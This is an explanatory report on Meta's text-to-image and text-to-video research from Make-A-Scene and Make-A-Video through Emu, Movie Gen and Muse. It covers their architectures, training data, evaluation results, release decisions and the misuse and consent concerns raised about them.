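# Meta's Make-A-Video and Its Image and Video Generation Research

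## Background and the image generators Make-A-Scene and Emu

Since 2022 Meta, the company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has built a series of AI systems that turn a written description, called a prompt, into an image (text-to-image models) or a short video (text-to-video models). Make-A-Scene, from March 2022, generates an image from a prompt and an optional rough sketch. Make-A-Video, from September 2022, generates short videos. Emu, from September 2023, is a family of image and video models used in Meta's products (the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence has unrelated models of the same name). Meta released Muse Image, its current image model, on July 7, 2026, together with a preview of Muse Video.

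Responsibility for this work moved between groups within Meta. *Make-A-Scene* (Gafni, Polyak and colleagues, 2022) lists Meta AI Research as its authors' affiliation. In February 2023 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced a new product group for generative AI. According to Axios' *Meta revamps AI unit to get generative tech into products* (2023), the aim was to get the researchers' language and image models into Instagram and Facebook faster, while other staff continued longer-term research outside the group. *Emu* (Dai, Hou and colleagues, 2023) came from the product side and lists the affiliation "GenAI, Meta". In mid-2025 Zuckerberg reorganized again. According to a memo obtained by Fortune (2025), he combined the foundations and product teams, a new model lab and FAIR, the fundamental AI research laboratory known for publishing openly, into one organization called Meta Superintelligence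 Labs, under Alexandr Wang. Muse Image is that organization's first image model.

### Tokens, transformers and diffusion

Make-A-Scene and Emu make images in two quite different ways.

Make-A-Scene represents pictures as tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary. In text, a token is a word or a piece of one. For a picture, an encoder divides the image into a coarse grid and replaces each cell with the closest entry in a learned codebook of 8,192 entries. A decoder turns the entries back into pixels. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, can then generate a picture's tokens as it would generate text. It is autoregressive, meaning that it produces one token at a time and each new token depends on all the earlier ones. At each step, the network assigns every item in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. The program converts these scores to probabilities and draws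 one token.

Emu is a diffusion model. It starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step until an image remains. The approach is still in use. Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (September 2026) describes a diffusion model that "progressively transforms random noise into a coherent image". Doing this on every pixel of a large picture takes a lot of computation. A latent diffusion model therefore works on a compressed version of the image, called the latent, and a decoder turns the finished latent into pixels.

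The prompt also has to be turned into numbers before the network can use it. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or an image. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, produces embeddings for both in the same space, so a caption and a matching picture get similar lists. This means its text embeddings can steer an image generator, and the distance between a caption's embedding and a picture's gives a rough score of how well they fit. Emu's developers used CLIP for both purposes.

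### Make-A-Scene

Text prompts give little control over an image's composition. Meta's *Greater creative control for AI image generation* (2022) uses the example of a prompt for a painting of a zebra riding a bike. The zebra may end up on the left or the right, facing either way, and larger or smaller than the bicycle, and no reasonable sentence could specify all of that. To give users more control, Gafni and colleagues added a layout between the text and the image.

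Make-A-Scene's transformer processes a sequence of 256 text tokens, 256 scene tokens and 1,024 image tokens, in that order. The scene tokens encode a segmentation map, an image divided into labeled regions such as sky, tree or person. The map has 159 channels: 133 for panoptic categories, which cover objects and backgrounds in general, 20 for parts of people, 5 for parts of the face (eyebrows, eyes, nose, outer mouth and inner mouth), and 1 for the edges between regions. The edge channel keeps two adjacent people from merging into one region. It also gives small regions more weight, because they have more perimeter relative to their area.

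A user can sketch the layout or take it from an existing picture, and an encoder then converts it into the 256 scene tokens. If the user gives only text, the transformer generates the scene tokens itself before generating the image. Nothing in the training forces the image to match the layout, so the network could ignore it, but Gafni and colleagues found that both text and layout firmly controlled the image. They could take the layout of a photograph, relabel the grass as sand and the sky and trees as sea, and get a beach. The method also worked for subjects that have no label. For a mouse hunting a lion, they drew the mouse with the "elephant" label and the lion with the "cat" label, and relied on the text to specify the animals.

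The encoder and decoder limit image quality, because the transformer can only produce pictures that the decoder can reconstruct. The problem is worst for faces, which take up few pixels and in which viewers readily notice errors. Gafni and colleagues therefore added terms to the loss, the number that training minimizes. For each face, they ran the original and reconstructed crops through a separate face-recognition network and penalized differences between its internal responses at several layers. In the layout encoder, they weighted errors on the five face parts twenty times as heavily as other errors. Only the version of the model that produces 512 × 512 pixel images had a similar term for salient objects, which used a general image-recognition network.

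The last ingredient is classifier-free guidance, a way to make the output follow the prompt more closely. Gafni and colleagues borrowed it from diffusion models. During the final 30,000 of 170,000 training steps they blanked out the prompt a fifth of the time, so that the network also learned to continue a sequence without any text. At generation time it runs twice in parallel, once with the prompt and once with an empty one, and the program combines the two sets of scores:

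`logits_cf = logits_uncond + α(logits_cond − logits_uncond)`

If a token scores 1.0 without the prompt and 2.0 with it, its guided score at α = 3 is 1.0 + 3 × (2.0 − 1.0) = 4.0. A rival token that the prompt makes slightly less likely might score 1.5 without the prompt and 1.2 with it, for a guided score of 1.5 + 3 × (−0.3) = 0.6. Without guidance, the favored token leads by 0.8, which makes it about 2.2 times as probable as the rival. With guidance, it leads by 3.4, and the ratio is about 30 to 1. Setting α to 1 gives the ordinary prompted scores. Gafni and colleagues used 5 by default and found that 3 worked as well. The program discards the lower-scoring half of the vocabulary, draws one token from the rest using the guided scores, and feeds it to both runs.

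Make-A-Scene had 4 billion parameters and trained on 35 million text-image pairs from four public collections: CC12M, Conceptual Captions, and parts of YFCC100M and RedCaps. Its results were strong for early 2022. The main automatic measure was FID, which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones; lower is better. On 30,000 captions from MS-COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, Make-A-Scene scored 7.55 when its training had included MS-COCO images, and the closest competitor, LAFITE, scored 8.12. Without MS-COCO images in training, Make-A-Scene scored 11.84 and the closest competitor, OpenAI's GLIDE, scored 12.24. Real photographs compared with other real photographs score 2.47.

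Gafni and colleagues trusted human evaluation more than FID. They showed evaluators 500 pairs of images per question, with five people judging each pair, and counted majority votes. Against DALL-E, OpenAI's first image generator, Make-A-Scene won 81.8% of the votes on image quality, 81.0% on photorealism and 65.9% on match to the text. Against CogView, a Chinese model of similar design, it won between 87.8% and 94.2%. However, the DALL-E in this test was Meta's own re-implementation, and the human evaluation did not include GLIDE, the competing model with the closest FID score.

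The layout contributed less to Make-A-Scene's FID score than the model's name suggests. When Gafni and colleagues added their components one by one, the scene tokens made FID slightly worse (18.01 to 19.16), although evaluators preferred the new images on all three questions. The face terms then lowered FID to 14.45, and guidance lowered it to 7.55, the largest single gain. The layout did improve FID when a scene was supplied along with the text, lowering the score to 4.69.

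In July 2022 Meta added a test of the sketch feature. Evaluators compared an image made from text alone with one made from text and a layout, and judged the second to fit the layout better 99.54% of the time. This is unsurprising, since the first was made without the layout. The image made with a layout also matched the text better in 66.3% of cases, which is more informative. The "sketches" were segmentation maps of real pictures, so the test did not show how well the system handled clumsy drawings.

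### Emu

By 2023 text-to-image models could draw a very wide range of subjects, but the aesthetic quality of their images was a weak point. Dai and colleagues split training into two stages. Pre-training teaches the model what things look like, and then a stage they call quality-tuning trains it a little further on a very small set of beautiful images.

Emu's pre-trained model is a latent diffusion model that outputs 1024 × 1024 pixel images. Its autoencoder, the encoder-decoder pair that compresses and restores images, shrinks each side by a factor of eight, to a grid of 128 × 128. Most earlier designs kept 4 numbers at each grid position and lost small details. Emu keeps 16, which made the restored images much closer to the originals on standard measures while still reducing each image from about 3.1 million numbers to about 262,000. The model denoises with a U-Net, a network that narrows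 and then widens again so it can handle both the overall scene and the fine detail. The U-Net has 2.8 billion trainable parameters and receives the prompt as embeddings from CLIP and from T5, a language model. Pre-training used 1.1 billion text-image pairs from an internal Meta dataset and moved from low to high resolution.

For the second stage, the team started again from a pool of billions of images. Automatic filters removed offensive content, images with too much text, images with low aesthetic scores and images that CLIP judged a poor match for their captions, which left a few hundred million. Further filters balanced the subjects and used what Dai and colleagues call proprietary signals, such as the number of likes, to reduce the pool to 200,000. Trained generalist annotators cut these to 20,000 by removing mediocre images. Specialists in photography then chose 2,000, judging composition,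 lighting, color and the separation of subject from background. They were also asked whether each picture was among the best they had ever seen of its subject. People wrote a new caption for each of the 2,000.

The team kept fine-tuning short, using batches of 64 images and stopping within 15,000 iterations even though the loss was still falling. At that limit, the model has trained on each of the 2,000 images about 480 times. Dai and colleagues warn that training longer makes it overfit and narrows the range of things it can draw.

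The Emu team's hypothesis is that 2,000 pictures are enough for tuning because the model, pre-trained on 1.1 billion, can already produce beautiful images but does not do so reliably. Tuning then only has to narrow its output to the better part of what it can already make, without teaching it any new subject. The best evidence comes from a test with even fewer pictures. Before tuning, the model won 24.8% of comparisons on visual appeal against SDXL 1.0, a leading publicly available model from Stability AI. It won 60.3% after tuning on a random 100 of the pictures, and 67.0% after tuning on all 2,000. A hundred photographs cannot have taught it much about the world, so most of the ability must have been there already. However, the team also raised a noise setting that encourages high contrast, from 0.02 at the end of pre-training to 0.1 during tuning, and they report no test that separates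 its effect from that of the photographs.

The main tests used 1,600 prompts from PartiPrompts, a common benchmark, and 2,100 "Open User Input" prompts that Meta based on what people ask such systems for. To judge visual appeal, five annotators compared each pair of images side by side without seeing the prompt, and chose one or called a tie. To judge faithfulness to the text, three annotators saw the prompt as well.

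| Comparison | Measure | PartiPrompts | User-style prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emu against the same model before tuning | Visual appeal | 82.9% to 15.4% | 91.2% to 7.9% |
| Emu against the same model before tuning | Faithfulness to the text | 36.7% to 21.0% | 47.9% to 18.5% |
| Emu against SDXL 1.0 | Visual appeal | 68.4% to 29.5% | 71.3% to 27.5% |

Ties account for the remainder in each cell. Faithfulness improved as a side benefit, which Dai and colleagues attributed to the handwritten captions. They also quality-tuned two other types of model, one that runs diffusion directly on pixels and one built like Google's 2023 model Muse (unrelated to Meta's Muse), and both improved.

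Meta ran these comparisons of its own model itself, and half of the evidence comes from prompts it assembled. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that other annotators or prompts could give different results. They report only visual appeal for the comparison with SDXL, and since the annotators did not see the prompt, an image could win while ignoring what the user had asked for. The preferences also don't measure whether the model is safe or its images are truthful, and visual polish can make a false image more convincing. Dai and colleagues say that Emu may produce biased, misleading or offensive images.

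### Muse Image

Meta quickly put Emu into products, using it for image generation in chats and then, as BetaNews' *Imagine* reported, for a free website in the United States. In August 2025, according to Engadget's *Meta is licensing Midjourney's AI image and video tech*, Meta licensed what Wang called the "aesthetic technology" of Midjourney, an independent image-generation company, for future models. Meta's launch posts for Muse Image do not mention Midjourney, so it is unknown whether the model uses any of that technology.

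Make-A-Scene and Emu each go from prompt to picture in a single run, while Muse Image can take several steps in between. Meta's *Introducing Muse Image* (2026) describes a model that works with Muse Spark, the company's language model, to plan a layout, look up current information on the web and combine several reference pictures before it draws. According to a more technical post, Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* (2026), the model makes a poster with a working QR code by writing and running a program that generates the code, checking the result, and then building the scene around it. It also revises its drafts, editing small faults locally and starting over when they are large. In one of Meta's examples, a formula on a magazine page was missing its division slash, and the model corrected it before showing the page. The model began revising during reinforcement learning, in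 which a model gets a reward for better results, because revised images received higher rewards. Meta did not program it to do so.

Meta also reports that quality rises roughly log-linearly with the amount of computation used per image, so each doubling adds about the same amount to the model's rating in human comparisons. Generating many images and keeping the best helps at first and then levels off, while using the same computation for reasoning keeps improving quality. These findings come from internal tests, which Meta shows as charts without describing the prompts or the judges. The outside evidence is the model's rank on Arena, a public site where people vote between competing outputs. On July 5, 2026, it ranked second for both generating images from text and editing images. The Decoder's *Muse Image is technically impressive* notes that OpenAI's GPT Image 2, which works in a similar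 way, was ahead in every category.

The wider field has moved in this direction too. In *Agentic Visual Generation*, Huang, Tu and colleagues (2026) sort image and video systems by how late in the process a controlling program can still change what happens next. A generator that runs once, like Make-A-Scene or Emu, is at level 0. At level 3, the controller changes its next step based on an intermediate result. Muse Image belongs there if Meta's description is right, but Huang and colleagues would want evidence that the intermediate result affects the next step, and they assign doubtful cases to the lower level.

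An outsider would find it hard to check, because Meta has published much less about this model than about the earlier two.

| | Make-A-Scene (2022) | Emu (2023) | Muse Image (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of model | Autoregressive transformer | Latent diffusion | Not published |
| Parameters | 4 billion | 2.8 billion in the U-Net | Not published |
| Training images | 35 million pairs, public collections named | 1.1 billion pairs, internal dataset | More than 10 trillion tokens of images and video, datasets not named |
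| Effect of each component | Table of scores | Scores by number of tuning images | Charts from internal tests |

Meta had become less open about its image generators before Muse. In 2022 it said it trained Make-A-Scene on public datasets for transparency, so that others could study the system's biases, but it later trained Emu on internal data. The Emu paper still explains the method in enough detail for another team to try it on its own data, which the Muse Image posts do not. Meta mentions "visual tokens", but the model could still be autoregressive, a diffusion model or some mixture.

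The little that is known about the training data comes from Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a form completed for the European Union. It gives very broad size ranges, a cutoff of April 2026, and the kinds of sources used, including public Instagram and Facebook posts. Meta names no datasets in the section for listing large public ones. AIAL's *Muse Image* (2026), an outside evaluation of the form, gave it a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Commercial competition does not fully explain why Meta discloses so little, since Microsoft also sells image generation and discloses its model type and kind of training loss in its model card. Developers can now test the pictures Muse Image produces through Meta's programming interface, but they cannot use it to check Meta's account of how the model produces them.

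## How Make-A-Video and its successors generate video

In 2022 developers of image generators could train on billions of captioned pictures, because web pages often attach a short description to an image. No captioned video collection was that large. Two earlier text-to-video systems, CogVideo from China and Google's Video Diffusion Models, each used about 10 million privately collected captioned clips. *Make-A-Video* (Singer, Polyak et al., 2022) describes a model that doesn't need captioned video. It learns what things look like and what people call them from captioned images, and how things move from videos without captions. Captioned images already cover many actions. A captioned photo of a woman drinking coffee, for example, links the words to the scene, so the model only has to learn the movement from video.

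### One prompt through the pipeline

Make-A-Video is a chain of five networks. The sample prompts on Singer and colleagues' project page include "a teddy bear painting a portrait".

The first network, called the prior, turns this text into a CLIP image embedding, like that of a picture of a teddy bear as it paints. The later networks don't receive the text. The decoder, a diffusion model, generates 16 frames of 64 × 64 pixels from the embedding. It also takes a frame rate as input, which determines how much time passes between frames and so how far the bear's arm moves from one to the next. A third network, for interpolation, adds four frames in each of the 15 gaps, which gives 16 + 15 × 4 = 76 frames. Two upscalers then enlarge the frames, first to 256 × 256 pixels and then to 768 × 768.

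An upscaler has to add detail that the smaller frames lack, such as the bear's individual hairs. If the hairs differ from frame to frame, the video flickers. The first upscaler therefore processes the frames together. Memory limits and a lack of high-resolution video ruled this out for the second one, which enlarges each frame separately. Singer and colleagues start it from the same random noise for every frame, which encourages similar details across frames.

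| Network | Output | Text in training | Video in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | Image embedding | Yes, image captions | No |
| Decoder | 16 frames, 64 × 64 | No | Yes |
| Interpolation | 76 frames | No | Yes |
| First upscaler | 256 × 256 | No | Yes |
| Second upscaler | 768 × 768 | No | No, images only |

The decoder can train on uncaptioned video because CLIP can compute an image embedding from any picture. It trains first on still images and then on 16-frame samples from videos, at rates between 1 and 30 frames per second. Video training starts at the higher rates, where little changes between frames, and moves toward the lower ones.

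The interpolation network takes a video with some frames blanked out, plus a mask marking the missing frames, and fills them in. The same design can animate a photograph by treating it as the first frame and everything after it as missing.

### Adding time to an image model

The decoder began as an image model, so its layers did not account for time. It has two main kinds of layer, convolution and attention. A convolution slides a small filter across the picture and combines neighboring values. Attention compares every position with every other, so distant parts of a picture can influence each other. Both could in principle work on a whole video as a three-dimensional block, but this would take a lot of computation, and Singer and colleagues judged the memory required for attention to be infeasible.

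They split each operation in two instead. A two-dimensional convolution works within each frame, and a one-dimensional convolution then works along time, at one position across frames. Attention gets the same treatment. Two illustrations, with sizes chosen for easy arithmetic, show the savings:

- A filter three values wide in every direction needs 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weights for each pair of input and output channels. Split in two, it needs 9 + 3 = 12.
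- Sixteen frames with 16 × 16 positions each have 4,096 positions in total, and full attention compares about 16.8 million pairs (4,096²). Attention within frames takes 16 × 256² pairs and attention along time takes 256 × 16², about 1.1 million together.

The drawback is that a patch in one frame can no longer attend directly to a patch at a different position in another frame. Information must pass between them in two steps, one across space and one across time.

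The split also protects what the image model has learned. The spatial layers start with their trained weights, and each new temporal layer starts as the identity, passing its input through unchanged. Before video training, the network therefore produces 16 separate pictures of teddy bears painting, each a good match for the prompt but unrelated to the others. Video training only has to teach it how the frames fit together. CogVideo's developers had also added temporal layers to an image model, but they froze the old layers, whereas Singer and colleagues trained the old and new layers together.

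### Training data and results

Singer and colleagues trained the image networks on 2.3 billion English image-text pairs from the public LAION-5B dataset, after filtering out sexual images, toxic captions and pictures that probably had watermarks. The decoder and the interpolation network learned motion from WebVid-10M, a public set of about 10 million video clips. The first upscaler trained on these clips and another 10 million from HD-VILA-100M. WebVid-10M includes captions, but the team did not use them.

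For one automatic test, Singer and colleagues generated a clip for each of the 59,794 test captions in MSR-VTT, a standard set of captioned videos. Make-A-Video's FID was 13.17 (lower is better), compared with 23.59 for CogVideo with English prompts and 47.68 for NÜWA, an earlier model that had trained on MSR-VTT. But FID treats frames as stills, so a clip with good-looking frames and jerky motion can still score well. Make-A-Video also did better on UCF-101, a set of human-action videos, scoring 367 to CogVideo's 702 on a related measure that takes motion into account. That measure covers only 16 frames, about half a second, which Singer and colleagues consider too short for practical use.

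The human evaluation is more informative. Singer and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, what they would want to generate with a text-to-video system. They removed requests that were incomplete, too abstract or offensive, and kept 300. Five annotators judged each pair of clips. For quality, 77.15% of raters preferred Make-A-Video to CogVideo with English prompts, and 71.19% preferred it for its match to the text. The annotators saw clips at 256 × 256 pixels, so the second upscaler did not affect this result. Interpolation had a smaller lead when tested on its own. Raters chose it over FILM, an existing interpolation method, for realistic motion 62% of the time on these prompts and 54% on another set.

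The main limitation is that the model cannot learn words whose meaning appears only in motion, because its training videos have no captions. Singer and colleagues give the example of a person waving a hand from left to right or from right to left. A photograph of the wave looks the same either way, so image captions don't help. Singer and colleagues also leave longer videos, with several scenes and events that tell a more detailed story, to future work.

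### Emu Video makes a picture first

*Emu Video* (Girdhar, Singh and colleagues, 2023) also extended an image model but linked the text to the video differently. Make-A-Video links them through an embedding, which keeps the general content of a picture but loses many of its details. Emu Video generates a picture from the prompt, then generates a video from both the picture and the prompt. Because the picture already shows what the scene looks like, the model only has to predict how it will change.

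A single latent diffusion model generates an image with its temporal layers switched off, then runs again with them on to generate the video. The input to the second run includes the compressed image, a mask that marks it as the first frame, and noise for the frames to be generated. This run produces 16 frames of 512 × 512 pixels covering four seconds, and an interpolation model increases the number of frames to 65. Training updates only the 1.7 billion temporal parameters and leaves the 2.7 billion spatial parameters frozen, so that the model keeps the image generator's range of styles. The whole system has two networks and 6.0 billion parameters, compared with five networks and 9.6 billion parameters for Make-A-Video.

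Girdhar and colleagues also went back to captioned video, using 34 million licensed clips. A version trained on a tenth of the clips, for the same number of steps, still won about 43% of comparisons with one trained on all of them.

The first of two important training choices was the noise schedule. A diffusion model learns by removing noise added to real clips. Under the usual schedule, even the noisiest training example keeps a trace of the original clip, so the model never trains on the pure noise from which generation starts. The mismatch is worse for high-resolution video because neighboring pixels and frames share so much information. Girdhar and colleagues rescaled the schedule so that the last step is pure noise in training too.

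The second choice was to begin with an easier task. The model trained for 70,000 steps on one-second clips at 256 × 256 pixels, where each step takes less than a third of the time, and then for 15,000 steps at full resolution. To measure each choice, evaluators compared clips from models with and without it:

| Choice | Alternative | Preferred for quality | Preferred for match to text |
|---|---|---|---|
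| Image first, then video | Video directly from text | 70.5% | 63.3% |
| Pure noise at the last training step | Usual noise schedule | 96.8% | 88.3% |
| Low resolution first | Full resolution throughout, same budget | 81.8% | 84.1% |
| Extra tuning on 1,600 high-motion clips | No extra tuning | 65.1% | 79.6% |
| Frozen spatial layers | All layers trained in the second stage | 55.0% | 58.1% |

The image-first method is the paper's main idea, but the new noise schedule won its comparison by a much wider margin. However, Girdhar and colleagues found that the schedule helped the image-first model more than a model that generates video directly, where it mainly affected color.

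Starting from a picture can also produce a video that hardly moves. Emu Video uses the guidance technique described earlier for Make-A-Scene, with one weight for the image and another for the text. A higher image weight keeps the clip close to the picture, and a higher text weight produces more movement but less consistent objects. Before the extra tuning on high-motion clips, raising the image weight from 1 to 3 cut an automatic motion score from 2.87 to 0.25. After the tuning, the same change lowered it only from 14.9 to 11.3.

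In Emu Video's best-known result, evaluators preferred its quality to Make-A-Video's 96% of the time. The test used 307 prompts from the Make-A-Video work, and that project's team supplied clips that nobody had hand-picked. Girdhar and colleagues converted both models' clips to the same square format, frame rate and length (about 3.8 seconds) so that evaluators could not recognize a model by its format. Five people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Evaluators also had to select a reason for each choice, such as sharpness or smooth motion, which raised their agreement from 0.004 to 0.31 on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is complete agreement. That is still modest, but disagreement among raters cannot explain a result of 96%, because random votes would have split the wins about evenly.

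The figure also reflects differences in the two systems' underlying image models, training clips and noise schedules, so it does not isolate the value of making a picture first. The 70.5% in the table is a fairer estimate because Girdhar and colleagues held the image model, data, number of steps and trainable parameters constant. Evaluators preferred Emu Video mostly for its sharpness and smooth motion. In the few cases where Make-A-Video won, the main reason was that its objects stayed more consistent.

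Girdhar and colleagues list hands, faces, physics and longer clips as remaining weaknesses. Their design adds another, because the model recovers poorly if the first picture misrepresents the prompt.

### Movie Gen adds scale and sound

Meta's *Movie Gen* (2024) describes a much larger system, with a training set on the order of 100 million videos and a billion images. It also addresses the caption shortage differently. The Movie Gen team fine-tuned a video version of Llama 3, Meta's language model, to write a caption for every training clip, in about 100 words on average. A separate classifier recognized 16 kinds of camera movement, such as zooming out or panning left, and the team added its high-confidence predictions to the captions. Users can therefore request a camera movement by name, whereas Make-A-Video had no way to learn which names go with which movements.

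Movie Gen Video is a transformer with 30 billion parameters, built much like Llama 3. An autoencoder first compresses the video eightfold in height, width and time. For 256 frames of 768 × 768 pixels, this leaves a block of 32 × 96 × 96 positions, which the model groups into 2 × 2 patches, giving 73,728 tokens. Every token attends to every other across the whole clip, whereas Make-A-Video split attention between space and time. Each attention operation therefore covers about 5.4 billion pairs, over 30 times as many as a split version would need. Meta trained the model on up to 6,144 Nvidia H100 chips.

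The team also replaced the usual diffusion training with flow matching. The training program mixes a real clip with noise in a proportion set by t, which runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the clip). The model learns the direction and speed that lead from noise to clip. Suppose one number in the compressed video should be 3 and its noise value is −1. At t = 0.25 the mixture is 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × (−1) = 0, and the correct speed is 3 − (−1) = 4. Moving at that speed for the remaining 0.75 gives 0 + 0.75 × 4 = 3. Because t = 0 is always pure noise, flow matching avoids the mismatch that Girdhar and colleagues had to repair.

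The model generates up to 16 seconds of video at 16 frames per second. It needs no interpolation network because the autoencoder compresses the video in time. A separate model with 7 billion parameters upscales the video to full HD. Meta further trained one version to put a particular person into a video from a photograph, and another to edit existing videos from written instructions. Meta reports that in its own tests, the model's overall video quality was better than that of Runway's Gen-3, Luma's model and OpenAI's Sora.

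Sound comes from a second model, Movie Gen Audio, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained using on the order of a million hours of audio. It takes a video and an optional text description and generates matching sound effects and music. It can also add background sound for things outside the picture and extend a soundtrack to several minutes.

### Muse Video

Meta says that Muse Video, its current video model, shares a pretraining base with Muse Image and has native audio. Its demonstrations include speech as well as sound effects and music. In one, a narrator explains Bernoulli's principle, and in another, a podcast host complains about the order of the alphabet. "Native" suggests that the model generates sound and picture together, unlike Movie Gen, which used two separate models, but Meta has not explained how it works. The launch post does not include the video model's architecture,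 parameter count or training data, or any ablations like those for Emu Video.

Meta acknowledges that Muse Video is weak at synchronizing sound with picture and at making fast motion physically accurate. Synchronization may matter more now that characters speak, because viewers quickly notice lips that don't match the words. The outside evidence on quality is again a ranking on Arena, where Muse Video was third for text-to-video on July 5, 2026. Google's Gemini Omni Flash and ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 ranked above it, according to *余家辉交卷！Meta MSL连发图像/视频模型* (2026), a report on the launch by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位.

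In July, Meta promised Muse Video "soon" to creators and in its Meta AI assistant, and The Next Web's *Meta debuts Muse Image, its first AI image model* said it was expected in the coming months. As of early December 2026, it still appears to be in preview. Some video generation has reached users under the Muse name. In November, Tom's Guide's *Meta's Muse AI can do TikTok dances now* reported that Wang had announced a feature that turns a user's Muse avatar into a dancing video, with Instagram Stories to follow. The feature may or may not run on Muse Video, and it is much narrower than the general text-to-video model Meta previewed.

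## What Meta released, what it withheld, and the misuse concerns

Meta published papers on its image and video generators from 2022 to 2024, but it has not released the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of any system in this table. With the weights, anyone can run a model on their own machines, retrain it and remove its safeguards. A paper explains the method. Code lets other engineers build the same network, but they must train it before it produces anything useful. A demo or hosted product lets people use the model while it stays on the company's computers.

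| System | What people outside Meta got | Meta's stated reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Make-A-Scene (2022) | Paper, trial access for a few artists | Called it exploratory research |
| Make-A-Video (2022) | Paper, sample clips, sign-up form | Wanted each step of release to be safe |
| Emu (2023) | Paper, image generation in Meta's products | None in the paper |
| Emu Video (2023) | Paper, sample clips | Called it fundamental research |
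| Movie Gen (2024) | Paper, sample clips, test prompts, trial access for some filmmakers | Cost, slow generation, risks judged model by model |
| Muse Image (2026) | Hosted product, developer interface | None in the launch posts |
| Muse Video (2026) | Demonstration clips | Still in development |

Meta gave its fullest explanation for withholding a model in the case of Movie Gen. Chris Cox, its product chief, wrote in October 2024 that the model was still too expensive and slow to become a product. Company spokespeople told Reuters that Meta was unlikely to offer it to developers as it had offered its Llama language models, because it considers the risks of each model separately. They would not discuss its assessment of Movie Gen. In June 2024, FAIR had released the weights of Chameleon, a model that can generate both text and images, but only in a version limited to producing text.

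By 2026 Meta was also keeping its main language model, Muse Spark, proprietary, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), though Zuckerberg said the Muse family would include new open-source models. Muse Image is so far available only as a hosted product. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta released Muse Video alongside Muse Image in July, but Meta described the video model at the time as "already in development".

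### The Make-A-Video demo

Meta AI's *Introducing Make-A-Video* (2022) promised a demo as well as a paper. Meta appears never to have opened a demo to the public, though it may have let some people try the system privately. In August 2026, the page by Singer and colleagues still offered only a form for people who wanted access to "any future releases".

Meta released neither code nor weights for Make-A-Video, so descriptions of it as open source are wrong. The wording of the announcement and the paper may have contributed to the mistake. Meta AI wrote of "openly sharing" its research and results, and Singer and colleagues said they used "solely open-source datasets", which refers only to the training data. Phil Wang, an independent developer, also wrote a version from the paper's description and put the code on GitHub under the system's name, without trained weights. Anyone who wanted to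 generate videos with it would first have had to train it, and Meta had used billions of images and millions of clips to train its own version.

### The concerns of 2022 and Meta's safeguards

When Meta announced Make-A-Video, James Vincent of The Verge warned that people could use such tools for misinformation and propaganda. He thought they were more likely to make non-consensual pornography to harass and intimidate women, given what people had already done with image generators and deepfakes. Singer and colleagues wrote in the Make-A-Video paper that their models "have learnt and likely exaggerated social biases, including harmful ones", but did not measure the bias.

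Meta's main safeguard was to filter sexual images and toxic captions out of the training data. A model trained on few images of naked bodies is worse at generating them, so this should help against pornography. However, Singer and colleagues describe these filters only for the captioned images, not for the video clips. The filters also do little against misinformation, because a model can learn to make a fake clip of a flood or a crowd from ordinary pictures. They don't remove bias either. If most pictures captioned "doctor" show men, a model can learn to depict doctors as men even if none of the captions are toxic.

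Meta's remaining safeguards were a sign-up list, a staged release, and a visible watermark on every video. A sign-up list lets a company choose who gets a system first, and a staged release lets it find problems while there are few users, but neither controls what someone does with a clip after downloading it. There was apparently no public demo, so outsiders had no chance to misuse Make-A-Video, and these safeguards were never tested in public use.

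### Withholding and openness

Google's researchers argued for withholding more directly than Meta did. In October 2022 they announced Imagen Video, a competing system, and said they would not release the model or its code until they had reduced the risks. They reported that they could filter out much of the explicit and violent content, but that social biases and stereotypes were harder to detect. Later events supported the worry about pornography. In early 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba released the weights of its Wan 2.1 video model, which it could not take back once people had downloaded them. 404 Media reported that hobbyists almost immediately adapted the model to make pornography.

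Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, argued for the opposite policy. His company had publicly released the weights of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in August 2022, a month before Make-A-Video. He told The New York Times that he trusted people and the community more than a central, unelected body controlling the technology. In 2024, Zuckerberg made a related argument for Llama, writing that open models should be safer because more people can examine them, but Meta didn't apply this reasoning to Movie Gen a few months later.

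Withholding one model could only delay misuse, because other developers were releasing theirs. The weights of CogVideo were already public when Meta announced Make-A-Video, and in March 2023 researchers at Alibaba released ModelScope, another text-to-video model. Both were too crude to make a convincing fake, though. Withholding a stronger model can still be useful when weaker ones are available, because even a delay of a year or two gives platforms and legislators time to prepare.

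Closed models also make research harder, as Meta's own paper shows. Singer and colleagues could run CogVideo on hundreds of prompts of their choice because it was public. For Google's closed Video Diffusion Models, they had only 28 clips from a website, which they noted might show the model at its best. Outsiders later had the same problem with Make-A-Video. The Emu Video team could compare its system properly with Make-A-Video because colleagues at Meta supplied the clips.

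Releasing code without weights is a weak compromise because it helps engineers understand the method but doesn't let anyone check how biased Meta's trained model was or how well the filters worked. The demo Meta promised would have been more useful for those checks and less risky than publishing the weights.

In 2023, Irene Solaiman, a policy researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, described the release of AI models as a gradient from fully closed to fully open, with hosted access in between. Hosting a model gives its developer more control, since the developer can block prompts, check outputs and ban users, but outside researchers learn less than they would from the weights. Hosting also makes misuse easier for people with no technical skill. Running downloaded weights takes suitable hardware and time to set up, whereas Meta can put an image generator into apps that billions of people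 already have, and must then filter whatever they type.

### Training data and consent

Singer and colleagues presented their use of public data as a form of transparency that would let others reproduce the work. The data was public in the sense that anyone could download it, but the people who made or appeared in the pictures and videos had not necessarily agreed to this use.

The day after Meta announced Make-A-Video, the technologist Andy Baio wrote on his blog Waxy about the sources of its training videos. Academic researchers had built WebVid-10M, the main dataset used to train the model on motion, from Shutterstock preview clips that still carried the stock-footage site's watermark. Microsoft researchers had assembled the other video dataset, HD-VILA-100M, from YouTube. Baio used the term "data laundering" for the pattern in which academics and nonprofits collect material for research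 and companies then use it to develop commercial technology. Make-A-Video never became a product, which weakens the charge in this case, but Meta did say that it wanted to make the technology available to the public eventually.

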